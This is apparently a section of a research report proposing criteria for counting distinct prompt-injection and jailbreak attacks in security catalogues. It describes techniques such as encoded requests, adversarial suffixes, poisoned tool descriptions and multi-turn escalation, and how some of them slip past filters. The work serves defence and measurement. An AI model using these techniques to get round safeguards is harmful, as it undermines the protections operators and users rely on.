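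A researcher could test the incentive argument using the version histories of several catalogues. Judges who don't know who proposed each added entry would use one written standard to decide whether it is a distinct attack, a split or a synonym. The researcher would then compare vendors' proposals with those from organisations that only use the catalogue, such as the banks that contribute to ATLAS. Vendors tend to work on the newest systems, so the comparison should match entries by target and release date. If the argument is right, vendors' proposals should include more splits and synonyms, especially in areas where they sell products.

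If half of vendors' additions were splits or synonyms, compared with 30% of everyone else's, such a study would need about 93 entries in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zenity's 31 entries would not be enough, so the study would have to combine contributions from several vendors.

Another approach is to compare a catalogue before and after its owner starts advertising the total, using other catalogues from the same months to control for new technology. CrowdStrike's list is a poor candidate because Pangea was already advertising the list's size before the sale.

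An experiment could test the motive more directly. Researchers could randomly divide 90 security professionals into three groups and ask everyone to organise the same hundred attacks. They would tell the first group that its employer planned to advertise the number of entries, the second that its members would have to maintain a test for every entry, and the third nothing about how anyone would use the list. If the first group made more entries than the third, the prospect of advertising would have caused extra splitting. If the second group made fewer than the third, the prospect of maintenance work would have discouraged splitting. The participants would have much less at stake than a company launching a product, so finding no difference would not rule out an effect in the market.

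## Criteria for giving two attacks separate entries

Any study of whether rewards cause splitting needs a written standard for when two attacks are distinct. Security organisations have used such standards to count ordinary software flaws for years, and two recent taxonomies of prompt injection have their own rules. These rules count different things, but most depend on what a defender would have to do about each item.

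### One fix, one identifier

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly disclosed software flaws identifiers so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Software makers and other authorised organisations assign these identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, separate flaws mainly by whether they are "independently fixable". If a developer can repair one flaw and leave another in place, each should get its own identifier. But if a program writes past the end of a block of memory only when a number has first grown too large to store, the two mistakes count as one vulnerability.

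The CVE programme used to group flaws by type, so two flaws of the same type in the same version of a program shared an identifier. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), prepared by the engineering institute HSSEDI for the US Department of Homeland Security, argued for changing this. Some people defined a flaw's type by its cause, others by its impact or the method of attack, and working out the type took a lot of research. HSSEDI expected the new test to cut the time needed to assign an identifier by about 10%.

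Two memory errors in different parts of the same software would have shared an identifier under the old method but can have one each under the new one. Changing the rule can therefore raise the count without anyone finding a new flaw. The programme also forbids applying rule changes to old identifiers, so its running total mixes several ways of counting.

The rules have different defaults for different kinds of doubt.

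| What remains unclear | Default |
|---|---|
| whether an issue deserves an identifier at all | assign one |
| whether two issues are independently fixable | one identifier for both |
| whether two affected products share the flawed code | separate identifiers |

The first two defaults would suit an attack catalogue because its compilers could record a doubtful attack promptly without counting it twice. The older method also limited what a researcher could gain by splitting up a discovery. If one person disclosed five flaws of the same type in the same version of a product within 48 hours, they got a single identifier, even if they had written five reports.

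CVE identifiers are a poor count of attack techniques because they are assigned to flaws in particular products. Damianakis and Psounis list separate identifiers for EchoLeak, the data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and for an attack that ran code through GitHub Copilot, though both are prompt injections. Ten products that don't share code could get ten identifiers even if the same technique works on all of them.

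Prompt injection also fits awkwardly under a rule about flaws that a product inherits by using another product's functions. Each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions, but otherwise they all share one. Someone who thinks no LLM can be made safe from injection could argue that all prompt injection flaws should share a single identifier. CVE Board minutes describe draft guidance on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers and note that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

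Under a further rule, bypassing a detection method that is widely known to be imperfect does not normally count as a vulnerability. This excludes much of what jailbreak catalogues list. For example, a new encoding that gets past a jailbreak filter would usually receive no identifier.

The test leaves room for argument even for ordinary software. The CVE Program leaves the meaning of "independently fixable" partly to the judgement of whoever assigns the identifier. *The CVE program's new rules*, by the code-security company Semgrep, found "still much ambiguity" in an earlier revision of the rules over flaws in shared components and protocols.

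### Levels of detail in CWE

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake rather than individual flaws. The *CWE Glossary* defines four levels of entry by how many of these five dimensions each one specifies: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource.

| Level | Dimensions usually specified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | a general theme | incorrect calculation |
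| Class | 1 or 2 | uncontrolled resource consumption |
| Base | 2 or 3 | a file path that escapes its permitted directory |
| Variant | 3 to 5 | taking the size of a pointer instead of the data it points to |

(A CWE variant is a type of weakness, not one concrete version of an attack.)

The number of dimensions is only a rough guide, and MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* gives slightly different figures. The definition of the base level is more useful. A base weakness is abstract but has enough detail to infer specific ways to detect and prevent it. Someone compiling a list of attacks could use the same standard to decide how narrow an entry should be.

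MITRE's *CWE-1427* is a single base-level entry covering prompt injection. It describes the weakness as a failure to separate outside input from the developer's instructions, and gives "prompt injection" as an alternative, attack-oriented name. MITRE warns that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause, so one entry may be too few. But hundreds of injection techniques could exploit this one weakness without adding to the number of weaknesses.

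CWE's own totals can also overstate the number of weaknesses. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, the April 2026 version had 1,386 entries, of which only 944 were weaknesses. The rest were categories and views, which organise the list. Seventeen weaknesses were relevant to AI, and only four of those were specific to it. Three of the four appear under two headings, so counting lines on the page would give 20 instead of 17. MITRE adds that it is still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses.

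CWE can record a combination of weaknesses as a chain, in which one weakness creates the conditions for another. For example, a number that is too large can lead to a memory error. MITRE gives a chain its own identifier only if it occurs often. This chain has one, so CWE has three entries for it, two for the weaknesses and one for their combination. If the same pair occurred in a real product, the CVE rules would count it once. Both totals are reasonable because CWE counts types of weakness, while CVE counts vulnerabilities in specific products.

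### Rules from two prompt injection taxonomies

Damianakis and Psounis set four conditions for adding a seventh class to PIAtlas:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. Nobody can express it as a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. It has a defence distinct from those aimed at the existing classes.

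A candidate that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. Two classes merge if models turn out to process the relevant parts of the text in a single decision, or if every technique in one class can be expressed in the other without changing its mechanism.

These rules are sensible, but they favour the existing classes. A new class must have its own defence, while an old class stays even if one defence turns out to cover both it and its neighbour. The match between classes and defences is also based more on argument than on experiment. For example, the taxonomy pairs fake system messages with defences that mark off untrusted text, and obfuscation with defences that decode text before checking it. These pairings are plausible, but they don't establish that either defence fails against the other class of attack.

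The rules for techniques are looser. A technique must be visible in the text, change the part that defines its class, act on the model rather than on a human reader or a detector, and not duplicate another technique. It does not need three sources or a separate defence. Most of the taxonomy's future growth will therefore probably be at the levels with the loosest rules.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injections along nine dimensions instead of sorting them into one set of classes. Each dimension has two categories, such as a trusted or untrusted source. A dimension must capture a distinction that no other dimension fully expresses, and moving an attack from one category to the other must materially change which defences cover it.

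An attack that planted a rule in Microsoft 365 Copilot's long-term memory illustrates the second condition. A defence that limits what untrusted text is allowed to cause covers an injected instruction that takes effect at once, but a rule saved in memory may return in a later session as trusted guidance. Stopping that requires controls on what the assistant stores and reuses.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet. A dimension can qualify because it changes what a defence must observe or where it must act, even if one product could handle both categories. The condition also applies in only one direction, since Chang and colleagues don't require each attack to have a defence that fails to stop the other. The Copilot case probably meets even that stricter test, because memory controls alone would presumably not stop the immediate attack.

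### Five tests

This report combines these rules into the following procedure, which no catalogue has adopted. Someone compiling a catalogue compares a candidate attack with the existing entries it most resembles, then applies five tests in order, starting with those that take the least effort and stopping at the first failure.

| Test | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Is it more than a listed attack under another name? | synonym |
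| Composition | Is it more than a combination of listed attacks? | composite record |
| Mechanism | Does it exploit a different property of the system? | tag or sub-entry |
| Defence | Does each attack have a defence that stops it and leaves the other working? | sub-entry |
| Evidence | Do independent sources attest it, and can trained raters tell it apart? | provisional sub-entry |

A candidate that passes all five becomes a full entry, and only full entries count towards the headline total.

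For the name test, the compiler should compare what the attacks do, preferably by running their code. A synonym still belongs in the catalogue, beneath the existing entry, because readers will search for it. If two full entries turn out to be the same attack, the compiler can choose between them as the CVE rules suggest, by considering which was published first and which people already use more.

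A composite record lists the parts of an attack and their arrangement. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* provides a form with seven fields, including the innocent-looking document that carries the text and the channel that returns the results. The form also records the attacker's aims in order, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Compilers could give common combinations their own identifiers, as MITRE does with chains, without adding them to the headline total.

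The only exception is a combination that repeatedly gets past defences that can stop each part alone. It should go on to the remaining tests as a single attack.

The mechanism test needs a written statement of the property that the attack depends on, such as a model trusting text formatted as a system message or an agent reusing text it has stored. If the candidate differs from a listed attack only in something that almost any attack could have, such as its language, channel or goal, the difference becomes a tag. This keeps the catalogue much shorter, since Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions need 18 tags but would need 2⁹ = 512 entries if every combination had its own. If the candidate is a narrower form of the same mechanism, it becomes a sub-entry, but only if someone has a use for it.

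A clever person compiling a list can nearly always describe two attacks as exploiting different properties, or the same one, by making the description more or less general. CWE's standard for the base level helps because it requires a property specific enough to suggest particular defences. The next test checks whether those defences actually affect the two attacks differently.

### Measuring separable defences

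Let aᵢ(d) be the success rate of attack i against a system with defence d. Attacks 1 and 2 separate at margin m if there are two defences, d and e, for which

a₁(d) − a₂(d) ≥ m and a₂(e) − a₁(e) ≥ m.

The first attack does clearly better than the second against one defence and clearly worse against the other.

| Attack | No defence | Fake system markers removed | Text decoded before checking |
|---|---|---|---|
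| Fake system message | 65% | 5% | 60% |
| Encoded request | 60% | 55% | 10% |

The encoded request succeeds 50 percentage points more often than the fake system message when a defence removes the markers, and 50 points less often when a defence decodes the text. The two attacks therefore get separate entries if the required margin is 50 points or less, although their success rates are almost the same without a defence.

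In the next invented example, one attack is merely stronger.

| Attack | No defence | Extra refusal training | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| Command with a threat | 85% | 70% | 40% |

The threat outperforms the plain command by 50 points after the extra training and by 35 points with the filter. The plain command doesn't do better against either defence, so the test fails at every positive margin. Adding the threat makes the command work more often, which may justify a sub-entry, but the results don't suggest that it needs a different defence.

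The undefended system must not count as one of the two defences. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time without a defence and 5% with one, while another succeeds 40% of the time either way. The first attack's success rate is 50 points above the second's without the defence and 35 points below it with the defence. The formula would give them separate entries at a margin of 0.35, even though no known defence stops the second attack but not the first. Each defence should therefore also reduce the success rate of the attack it is meant to stop by at least m. Both defences in the first example do so, by 60 and 50 points.

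A defence must also work on wording that its makers haven't seen. Otherwise a filter that blocks one exact sentence could separate any two texts, and every paraphrase could get its own entry. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the widely circulated wording. They treated the underlying mechanism as what carries over to new text. Success rates should likewise be averaged over many new wordings and requests.

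Compilers could choose m the way Tobias and colleagues set their threshold for bird species, by first measuring pairs that everyone accepts as distinct. They also need enough attempts. With 100 independent attempts for each attack and defence, the 50-point gaps in the first example have 95% confidence intervals of roughly 39 to 61 points, which is narrow enough to establish a margin of 0.3. With 20 attempts, the intervals run from about 25 to 75 points, which is too wide. A compiler who tries dozens of defences will also find some large gaps by luck, and should therefore confirm the chosen pair on new attempts.

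### Problems with the defence test

The result of this test depends on which defences exist, so two attacks may fail it only because nobody has yet built a defence that would separate them. Failure is therefore a reason to keep them in one entry for now, but it doesn't prove that they are the same.

Dependence on the set of defences can also make a catalogue grow. If success rates stay fixed, testing more defences can qualify two attacks for separate entries but can never disqualify two that already passed. A catalogue could therefore gain full entries every year just because its compilers had more products to test. Compilers should publish the set of defences they used and compare successive versions using the same set. They should also exclude defences that disrupt too much legitimate use, since a company could otherwise design a useless filter to justify an entry.

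Attackers adapt, so a gap between two attacks measured with old prompts may soon close. A tester can allow for this by giving both attacks the same time and money to find wording that gets past each defence. The written definition of each attack must stay fixed during the test. If someone gets past a decoder by dropping the encoding and faking a system message, that success counts toward the other attack. Compilers should also repeat the test when the models or defences change.

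The choice of model also matters because no defence can produce a large gap between the success rates of two attacks that almost never work. Success rates could easily be that low on models as resistant as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compiler would often have to compare attacks on weaker models. But two attacks that a defence affects differently on a weaker model may fail for the same reason on a stronger one.

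Separation also does not always sort attacks into neat groups. Suppose three attacks have the success rates below, each succeeds 70% of the time without a defence, and the margin is 0.3.

| Attack | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 65% |
| B | 30% | 40% |
| C | 55% | 15% |

A and C separate, with gaps of 50 points in each direction. B separates from neither, because its gaps with both are only 25 points. If the catalogue already lists B, A and C both become sub-entries and the total is one. If A comes first, C becomes a second full entry, B goes beneath one of them, and the total is two. The total therefore depends on the order in which people report the attacks. To avoid this, compilers should occasionally retest close neighbours together and give full entries to the largest set in which every pair separates, here A and C.

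Each attack needs only one set of results per defence, which can be reused in every comparison, so testing costs less than the number of pairs might suggest. A catalogue of 100 attacks has 4,950 pairs, but testing every attack 100 times against ten defences and an undefended system takes 110,000 attempts, or $5,500 at an assumed five cents each. Building and checking the attacks would probably cost much more. For a new candidate, the catalogue's compiler could test only the few entries closest to it.

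Some attacks can't be replayed against a model, such as those that involve phishing an employee or buying hardware. For these, the compiler has to reason from what people know about existing defences. When that leaves real doubt, the best default is a single entry, which is also the CVE programme's default for fixes.

The procedure limits only which distinctions add to the headline total, so defenders can keep any others they need. As in psychiatry, a category can be useful without being distinct. Testers can have separate sub-entries for Base64 and Morse code, for example, whether or not the two pass the defence test.

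### Sources and raters

PIAtlas's requirement of three independent sources is a reasonable starting point for the evidence test. The number is arbitrary, but independence matters, so a company's research paper, its blog post and the press coverage of both should count as one source.

A dangerous new attack may have only one source, and defenders shouldn't have to wait for two more. The catalogue should publish it immediately as a provisional sub-entry under the most similar existing entry. The total will then lag behind discovery, so compilers should report the number of provisional sub-entries alongside it.

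Raters should work from the written definitions and examples of both attacks, without knowing where the examples came from. They should not have designed the categories. They also need to see the user's task and the system's rules. Chang and colleagues point out that the same sentence can be an injection in one setting and a legitimate request in another.

Agreement can vary greatly depending on how it is measured. For PIAtlas's techniques, Damianakis and Psounis report exact agreement of only 56% but a micro-F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. The second figure is higher because micro-F1 gives credit for partly matching sets of labels. A catalogue that published only the higher score would make the boundaries between its entries look clearer than they are.

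A simple check for a single pair of attacks is to have two raters sort the same 100 examples, 50 of each attack. If the raters agree on 90 examples and each uses the two labels equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Their answers should also match the known labels, since both raters can misunderstand the distinction in the same way.

Raters could sort prompt injections into French and German with near-perfect agreement, but that wouldn't make them different attacks. Agreement therefore comes last in the procedure and can't make up for failing an earlier test.

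### What to publish with a total

Readers can't check a total unless the compilers also publish how they reached it. A catalogue should follow five rules:

- **State the level.** Give separate totals for full entries, sub-entries, composite records and tags. MITRE already does something similar in its notes for a 2026 CWE release, which list 16 new weaknesses, nine new groupings (its new name for categories) and three deprecated weaknesses.
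- **Publish a crosswalk.** Show what happened to every old entry, preferably in a machine-readable file like the one for ATT&CK.
- **List every kind of change.** Give a separate figure for each term of the accounting identity, and a reason for each change. The CVE rules already require an explanation when someone withdraws a published record, including after a merge.
- **Show maturity.** Say how many entries have been used in real attacks and how many have worked only in research.
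- **Publish the tests.** Give the margin, models, defences and dates behind each decision, and say which decisions rest on judgement alone.

If the compilers change their criteria, they should also recount the previous version under the new ones.

Suppose a catalogue with 100 full entries receives 30 proposals in a year. The compilers sort them as follows.

| Outcome | Proposals | Added to the headline total |
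|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 6 | 0 |
| Composite record | 9 | 0 |
| Tag | 4 | 0 |
| Sub-entry, including 3 provisional | 8 | 0 |
| Full entry | 3 | 3 |

They also merge two old entries that no longer qualify as separate, so the new total is 102. Of the three new full entries, two are discoveries and one is a known attack on a kind of system that the catalogue used to leave out. The catalogue's owner could still advertise 30 additions, but the release notes would show that only two were newly discovered attacks with full entries.

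## The criteria applied to disputed pairs

Existing catalogues disagree about how to treat the six pairs of attacks below. This makes the pairs useful for trying out the five tests (name, composition, mechanism, defence and evidence), but also unusual, so the verdicts don't show how often any catalogue splits attacks that belong together.

The defence test requires success rates for both attacks against the same defences. One experiment provides some of these rates for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The verdicts on direct and indirect injection and on gradual escalation rest on reasoning about what each defence can inspect or block, and a direct comparison could overturn them. The other three pairs fail the mechanism test, which is applied first.

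### Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

Kiribuchi and colleagues combine ATLAS's separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks into a single attack type. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list still classifies a jailbreak as an injection aimed at a safety violation, according to the crosswalk by Damianakis and Psounis. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers only text that overrides an operator's or user's instructions. By that standard, 20 of the 24 attack templates in Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark they used, are jailbreaks and don't belong in a collection of injections.

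An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, so the tests need cases that are clearly only one. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, and getting forbidden content from a model with no operator instructions is only a jailbreak. Neither technique is another name for the other or a combination that includes it. They also seem to exploit different properties. The injection works because the model gives the attacker's text priority over the shop's instructions, while the jailbreak gets the model to set aside its safety training, which AI companies rank above any instruction.

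Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) provide partial evidence on defences in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They ran 203 injections from a public dataset against guardrails, which are filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The injections didn't stop the guardrails from functioning, but the researchers concluded that guardrails need to detect injections as well as jailbreaks. This suggests that a jailbreak filter can leave injections working. The defence test would also need jailbreaks run against a defence built for injections. Those jailbreaks would probably still work, because a defence that stops a model from obeying fetched documents does nothing about a jailbreak that the user types.

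The standard benchmarks can't fill this gap. Iyer and colleagues compared HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods aimed at harmful output, with two benchmarks for AI agents, InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629). HarmBench shares no cell of their grid with the other two. Resistance to jailbreaks on HarmBench is therefore weak evidence of resistance to injection on AgentDojo, and vice versa.

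Whether to separate the two depends on what the catalogue is for. Someone estimating risk needs two entries, because exposure to one can be high when exposure to the other is low. For example, a company whose email assistant serves only its own staff may face little risk from jailbreaks but a high risk from attacks in incoming mail.

The distinction between jailbreaks and injections is less useful for writing detection rules. Damianakis and Psounis found that personas, instructions not to refuse and meaningless strings, all familiar from jailbreak research, recur in injections, so one rule can often detect both. *JavelinGuard* (2025), a paper on small models for screening prompts, argues for a single lightweight detector for both attacks.

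*JavelinGuard* treats an order to ignore earlier instructions as typical of jailbreaks, whereas PIAtlas lists the same order as an injection technique. Analysts using different definitions could label the same text differently, so a catalogue needs one written definition before anyone can measure whether its raters agree.

It is best to count the pair as two entries in the headline total and to give both labels to any attack that qualifies as both. OWASP could fairly object that a developer has to deal with both problems in the same application. That is a good reason to combine them in a list of ten priorities, but a weaker reason to combine them in a count of distinct attacks.

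### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis observe that the main industry standards share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Catalogues still classify the two differently. NIST gives them separate identifiers, ATLAS lists them as sub-techniques of one entry, and Kiribuchi and colleagues combine them into a single type. PIAtlas records the difference only as background information about an attack. Chang and colleagues exclude direct injection because they use the user's instructions to define the task that an injection interferes with.

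Direct and indirect injection differ in how much authority the text is supposed to have, as well as in channel. If they differed only in channel, the difference would be a tag under the mechanism test. Damianakis and Psounis summarise AI companies' rules as giving a user's message medium authority and a retrieved document or web page none. In a direct injection, someone who may give some instructions gives one that exceeds their authority, whereas in an indirect injection the model follows text that it should only have read. A model could always rank the operator above the user and still treat a sentence in an email as an instruction.

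Some defences appear to stop one of the two attacks but not the other, and this happens in both directions. An information-flow defence limits what untrusted content can cause an agent to do, so it can stop a malicious email from making the agent send files, but the user's own message can still direct the agent. The reverse happens with a payroll assistant that can open only the records the logged-in employee is allowed to see. An employee who types an injection to get a colleague's salary gets nothing, but an outsider who plants an instruction in a document that the payroll manager opens can still steal everyone's salary data, because the assistant is then acting with the manager's permissions.

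In the example, both attacks have the same goal, which a fair comparison requires. Limiting permissions, for instance, would not stop an employee from extracting the system prompt. With that qualification, the two attacks count as separate, full entries.

Raters would need a rule for cases where a user unknowingly pastes malicious text into a message. The company rules that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give no authority to text quoted inside a user's message, so the simplest rule is to classify the attack by who wrote the instruction. Under that rule, this case is indirect.

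Damianakis and Psounis would object that an attacker can build the same text in the same way for direct and indirect injection. They are right about construction, so the catalogue shouldn't repeat the split at lower levels. In their crosswalk, Cisco's 2025 taxonomy lists obfuscation three times, under direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks. Listing all 34 PIAtlas techniques under both direct and indirect injection would give 68 items without adding a technique.

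### Base64 and Morse code

An attacker can encode the same request in Base64 or in Morse code. In Damianakis and Psounis's crosswalk, NIST puts Base64 under "special encoding" and Morse under "character transformation". OWASP and ATLAS each cover both under one heading, and PIAtlas treats them as separate sub-techniques of one technique. Arcanum, another catalogue of prompt injections, lists them separately, and 26 of its items correspond to PIAtlas's single encoding technique.

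Chang and colleagues, by contrast, merge techniques most broadly. They put encodings and translations in one category because a reviewer has to convert either into a readable form before judging it.

Many published defence scores do not help here. Damianakis and Psounis found essentially no obfuscated templates in three collections often used to evaluate defences: ASB, InjecAgent and Open-Prompt-Injection. AgentDojo and the related benchmark AgentDyn have four between them, but these write the request as data for a tool instead of encoding it. A defence could therefore score very well on all five collections without being tested against Base64 or Morse. This omission matters because obfuscation was common in the LLMail-Inject competition, where people faced working defences.

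Comparing the Base64 and Morse versions directly could easily mislead. A filter that decodes only Base64 would stop the Base64 version but not the Morse version, and a Morse decoder would do the reverse. Both filters would work on wording their makers had never seen, so the two attacks would pass the defence test if they succeeded often enough without a defence. By the same reasoning, shifting every letter by three places and shifting every letter by four would count as two distinct attacks.

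Applying the mechanism test first prevents this. Base64 and Morse both rely on the model being able to read text that a filter can't. A filter that decodes many formats, or rejects whatever it can't read, could handle both. Encoding therefore counts as one entry, with Base64 and Morse as sub-entries.

This depends heavily on a judgement about mechanism, and Arcanum's compilers could object that testers should try both encodings because a model may read one better than the other. Listing the encodings as separate sub-entries meets that need without raising the headline total. The case also shows that the defence test isn't safe to use alone, since a narrow enough defence can separate almost any two forms of an attack.

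### GCG and the suffixes it finds

Iyer and colleagues track the GCG program and the meaningless "adversarial suffixes" it finds as two groups, which they say prevents double-counting. This separates mentions of the program from mentions of the suffixes, but the total of 2,521 includes both groups. Their grid still classifies GCG by its output, as obfuscation that gets past safety training.

According to Damianakis and Psounis's crosswalk, a 2026 survey by Hong and colleagues also has separate categories for gradient-based optimisation and for manipulating prefixes and suffixes. PIAtlas classifies only the resulting text, not the search method, usually as a "non-semantic sequence".

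GCG is a program and the strings it finds are its output, so the name test can't settle whether they need separate entries. The mechanism test can, because GCG affects the system under attack only through those strings and so exploits no property of the system that the strings don't. The string should have the entry, and GCG should be a tag for how the attacker found it.

The defence test can't be applied properly to GCG and its suffixes. If a tester runs a fixed set of GCG's suffixes against any defence, "GCG" and "the suffixes" have the same success rate. Running GCG again might produce suffixes that get past the defence, but that would only compare old suffixes with new ones.

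Iyer and colleagues could reply that the program and the string place different demands on an attacker. GCG needs gradients, so the attacker has to run it on a model whose internals they can access, while anyone can copy a published suffix. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore hinders the search but doesn't remove strings already in circulation. This difference matters for estimating who could carry out the attack, but a tag is enough to record it.

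"Adversarial suffix" is also an unreliable label. The crosswalk maps "adversarial suffix/prefix" in a 2025 Palo Alto Networks taxonomy to an ordinary instruction placed before or after the input. Merging techniques by name would therefore group these readable commands with gibberish strings.

Merging GCG with its suffixes leaves open whether the suffixes belong with encodings. PIAtlas puts both under obfuscation, which it defines as making text harder to inspect. Yet it describes non-semantic sequences as working on the model's processing "rather than on inspection". By that description, the suffixes exploit a different property from encodings and could deserve a full entry. A filter for improbable text might help against them, but decoding probably wouldn't, because they contain no hidden message.

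The audit has 492 groups for methods of generating attacks. The verdict on GCG doesn't show how many of the other methods have outputs that the audit also counts, because many of those outputs may never have had their own names.

### A web page and a tool description

An attacker can put the same malicious instruction on a web page or in the description that tells an agent what a tool does. ATLAS has separate entries for indirect injection and tool poisoning, and divides tool poisoning into three sub-techniques. OWASP's 2026 edition treats retrieved content and tool connections as different delivery surfaces within one entry. Damianakis and Psounis consider a poisoned tool a new channel for familiar constructions.

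An agent reads a web page only if it opens the page, while a tool's description can be in its context whenever the tool is available. The agent also needs the description to use the tool correctly, so it can't ignore all the instructions in it.

Whether this is a different mechanism depends on authority, as it did for direct and indirect injection. The company rules that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give high authority to a developer's own tool definitions but none to descriptions that arrive through MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. Under the MCP specification, developers should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. If an agent should distrust both the page and the description, obeying either is the same failure, and the channel should be recorded as a tag rather than counted as a separate mechanism.

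If the agent trusts the tool's description, a defence that restricts untrusted sources will let the instruction through. Chang and colleagues make trust in the source one of their nine dimensions, but their example involves emails rather than tools. It compares the same instruction sent by an outsider and by a colleague. A page on a company's internal site may be trusted, while a tool from an unknown server may not be. An instruction from a trusted source might therefore deserve a separate entry, but that distinction is different from the one between web pages and tools.

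MITRE could object that the two channels need different safeguards. A company can approve a tool's description before anyone uses it, but it can't approve every page on the web. It also has to block later changes to the tool, because an attacker can alter it after approval, which is called a "rug pull". These are good reasons for a defender to consider the channels separately. But as with the two decoders, a safeguard that covers only one channel will separate that channel from every other. If a catalogue treated this as proof that two techniques are distinct, it would need an entry for every place an agent can read.

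Under these criteria, indirect injection counts as one entry, with a tag for the channel. Risk estimates should use that tag. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Both figures cover the web, so neither can be used to estimate how many poisoned tools a company is likely to meet.

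### Escalation and a single appeal to commitment

In gradual escalation, often called Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns. An appeal to commitment can work similarly in one message, where the attacker gets the model to agree to a small step and then presents the real request as a consequence of that step. PIAtlas puts both under the technique "commitment". It labels each turn separately and treats the number of turns as part of the delivery.

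Other schemes separate appeals to commitment from escalation across turns. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts the first in its persuasion family and, according to the crosswalk, the second in its "data poisoning" family. ATLAS's jailbreak entry includes escalation as one of several strategies.

The mechanisms plausibly differ. In a real conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of what it reads next, whereas a single message can only claim that the model has agreed to something or forge a reply in which it does. Escalation may therefore exploit the model's tendency to continue in the direction of its own text, separately from any pull towards consistency. PIAtlas can't capture this difference because it classifies only what the attacker writes.

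A tester could check whether the model's replies contribute to the attack by replaying successful conversations in three forms: complete, with the model's replies removed, and with all the attacker's messages merged into one. If success fell sharply in both forms without the replies, the replies would be part of how the attack works. If the merged message succeeded as often as the complete conversation, Damianakis and Psounis would be right to treat the turns as delivery.

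The evidence on defences suggests only that those that work on a single message may fail when an attack is spread over several. A filter that checks each message by itself has a fair chance of catching the single appeal, because the lead-up and the request are together, but in an escalation every message can look harmless. *Guarding the Guardrails* argues that existing defences are weak against multi-turn jailbreaks because developers have assessed them only on single-turn prompts. Chang and colleagues warn that defences that inspect each document separately may similarly miss an injection divided among several documents.

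Splitting the two attacks would also require a defence that stops escalation but not the single appeal. Deleting the conversation's history after every message would achieve this, but it would ruin a chatbot for ordinary use. A monitor that reads the whole conversation would be more practical, but it could well catch both attacks. Until someone finds a usable defence that works only against escalation, the verdict is a sub-entry.

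Both sides could object to making multi-turn attacks a sub-entry. *Guarding the Guardrails* collected 1,364 conversations averaging almost three adversarial prompts each, and could reasonably say that multi-turn attacks are too important to put beneath another entry. Damianakis and Psounis might think that even a sub-entry confuses how an attack is constructed with how it is delivered. A sub-entry at least reminds testers to try several turns, and the compiler can promote it if someone finds the missing defence.

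### The verdicts

| Pair | Verdict | Deciding test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreak | two entries for counting and estimating risk; shared rules for detection | defence | one experiment, in one direction, and reasoning |
| Direct and indirect injection | split into two full entries | defence | reasoning |
| Base64 and Morse code | two sub-entries of one entry | mechanism | reasoning |
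| GCG and its suffixes | one entry for the string; GCG as a tag | mechanism | reasoning |
| Web page and tool description | one entry with a tag for the channel | mechanism | reasoning |
| Escalation over turns and a single appeal to commitment | sub-entry for escalation, for now | defence | reasoning, with support in one direction |
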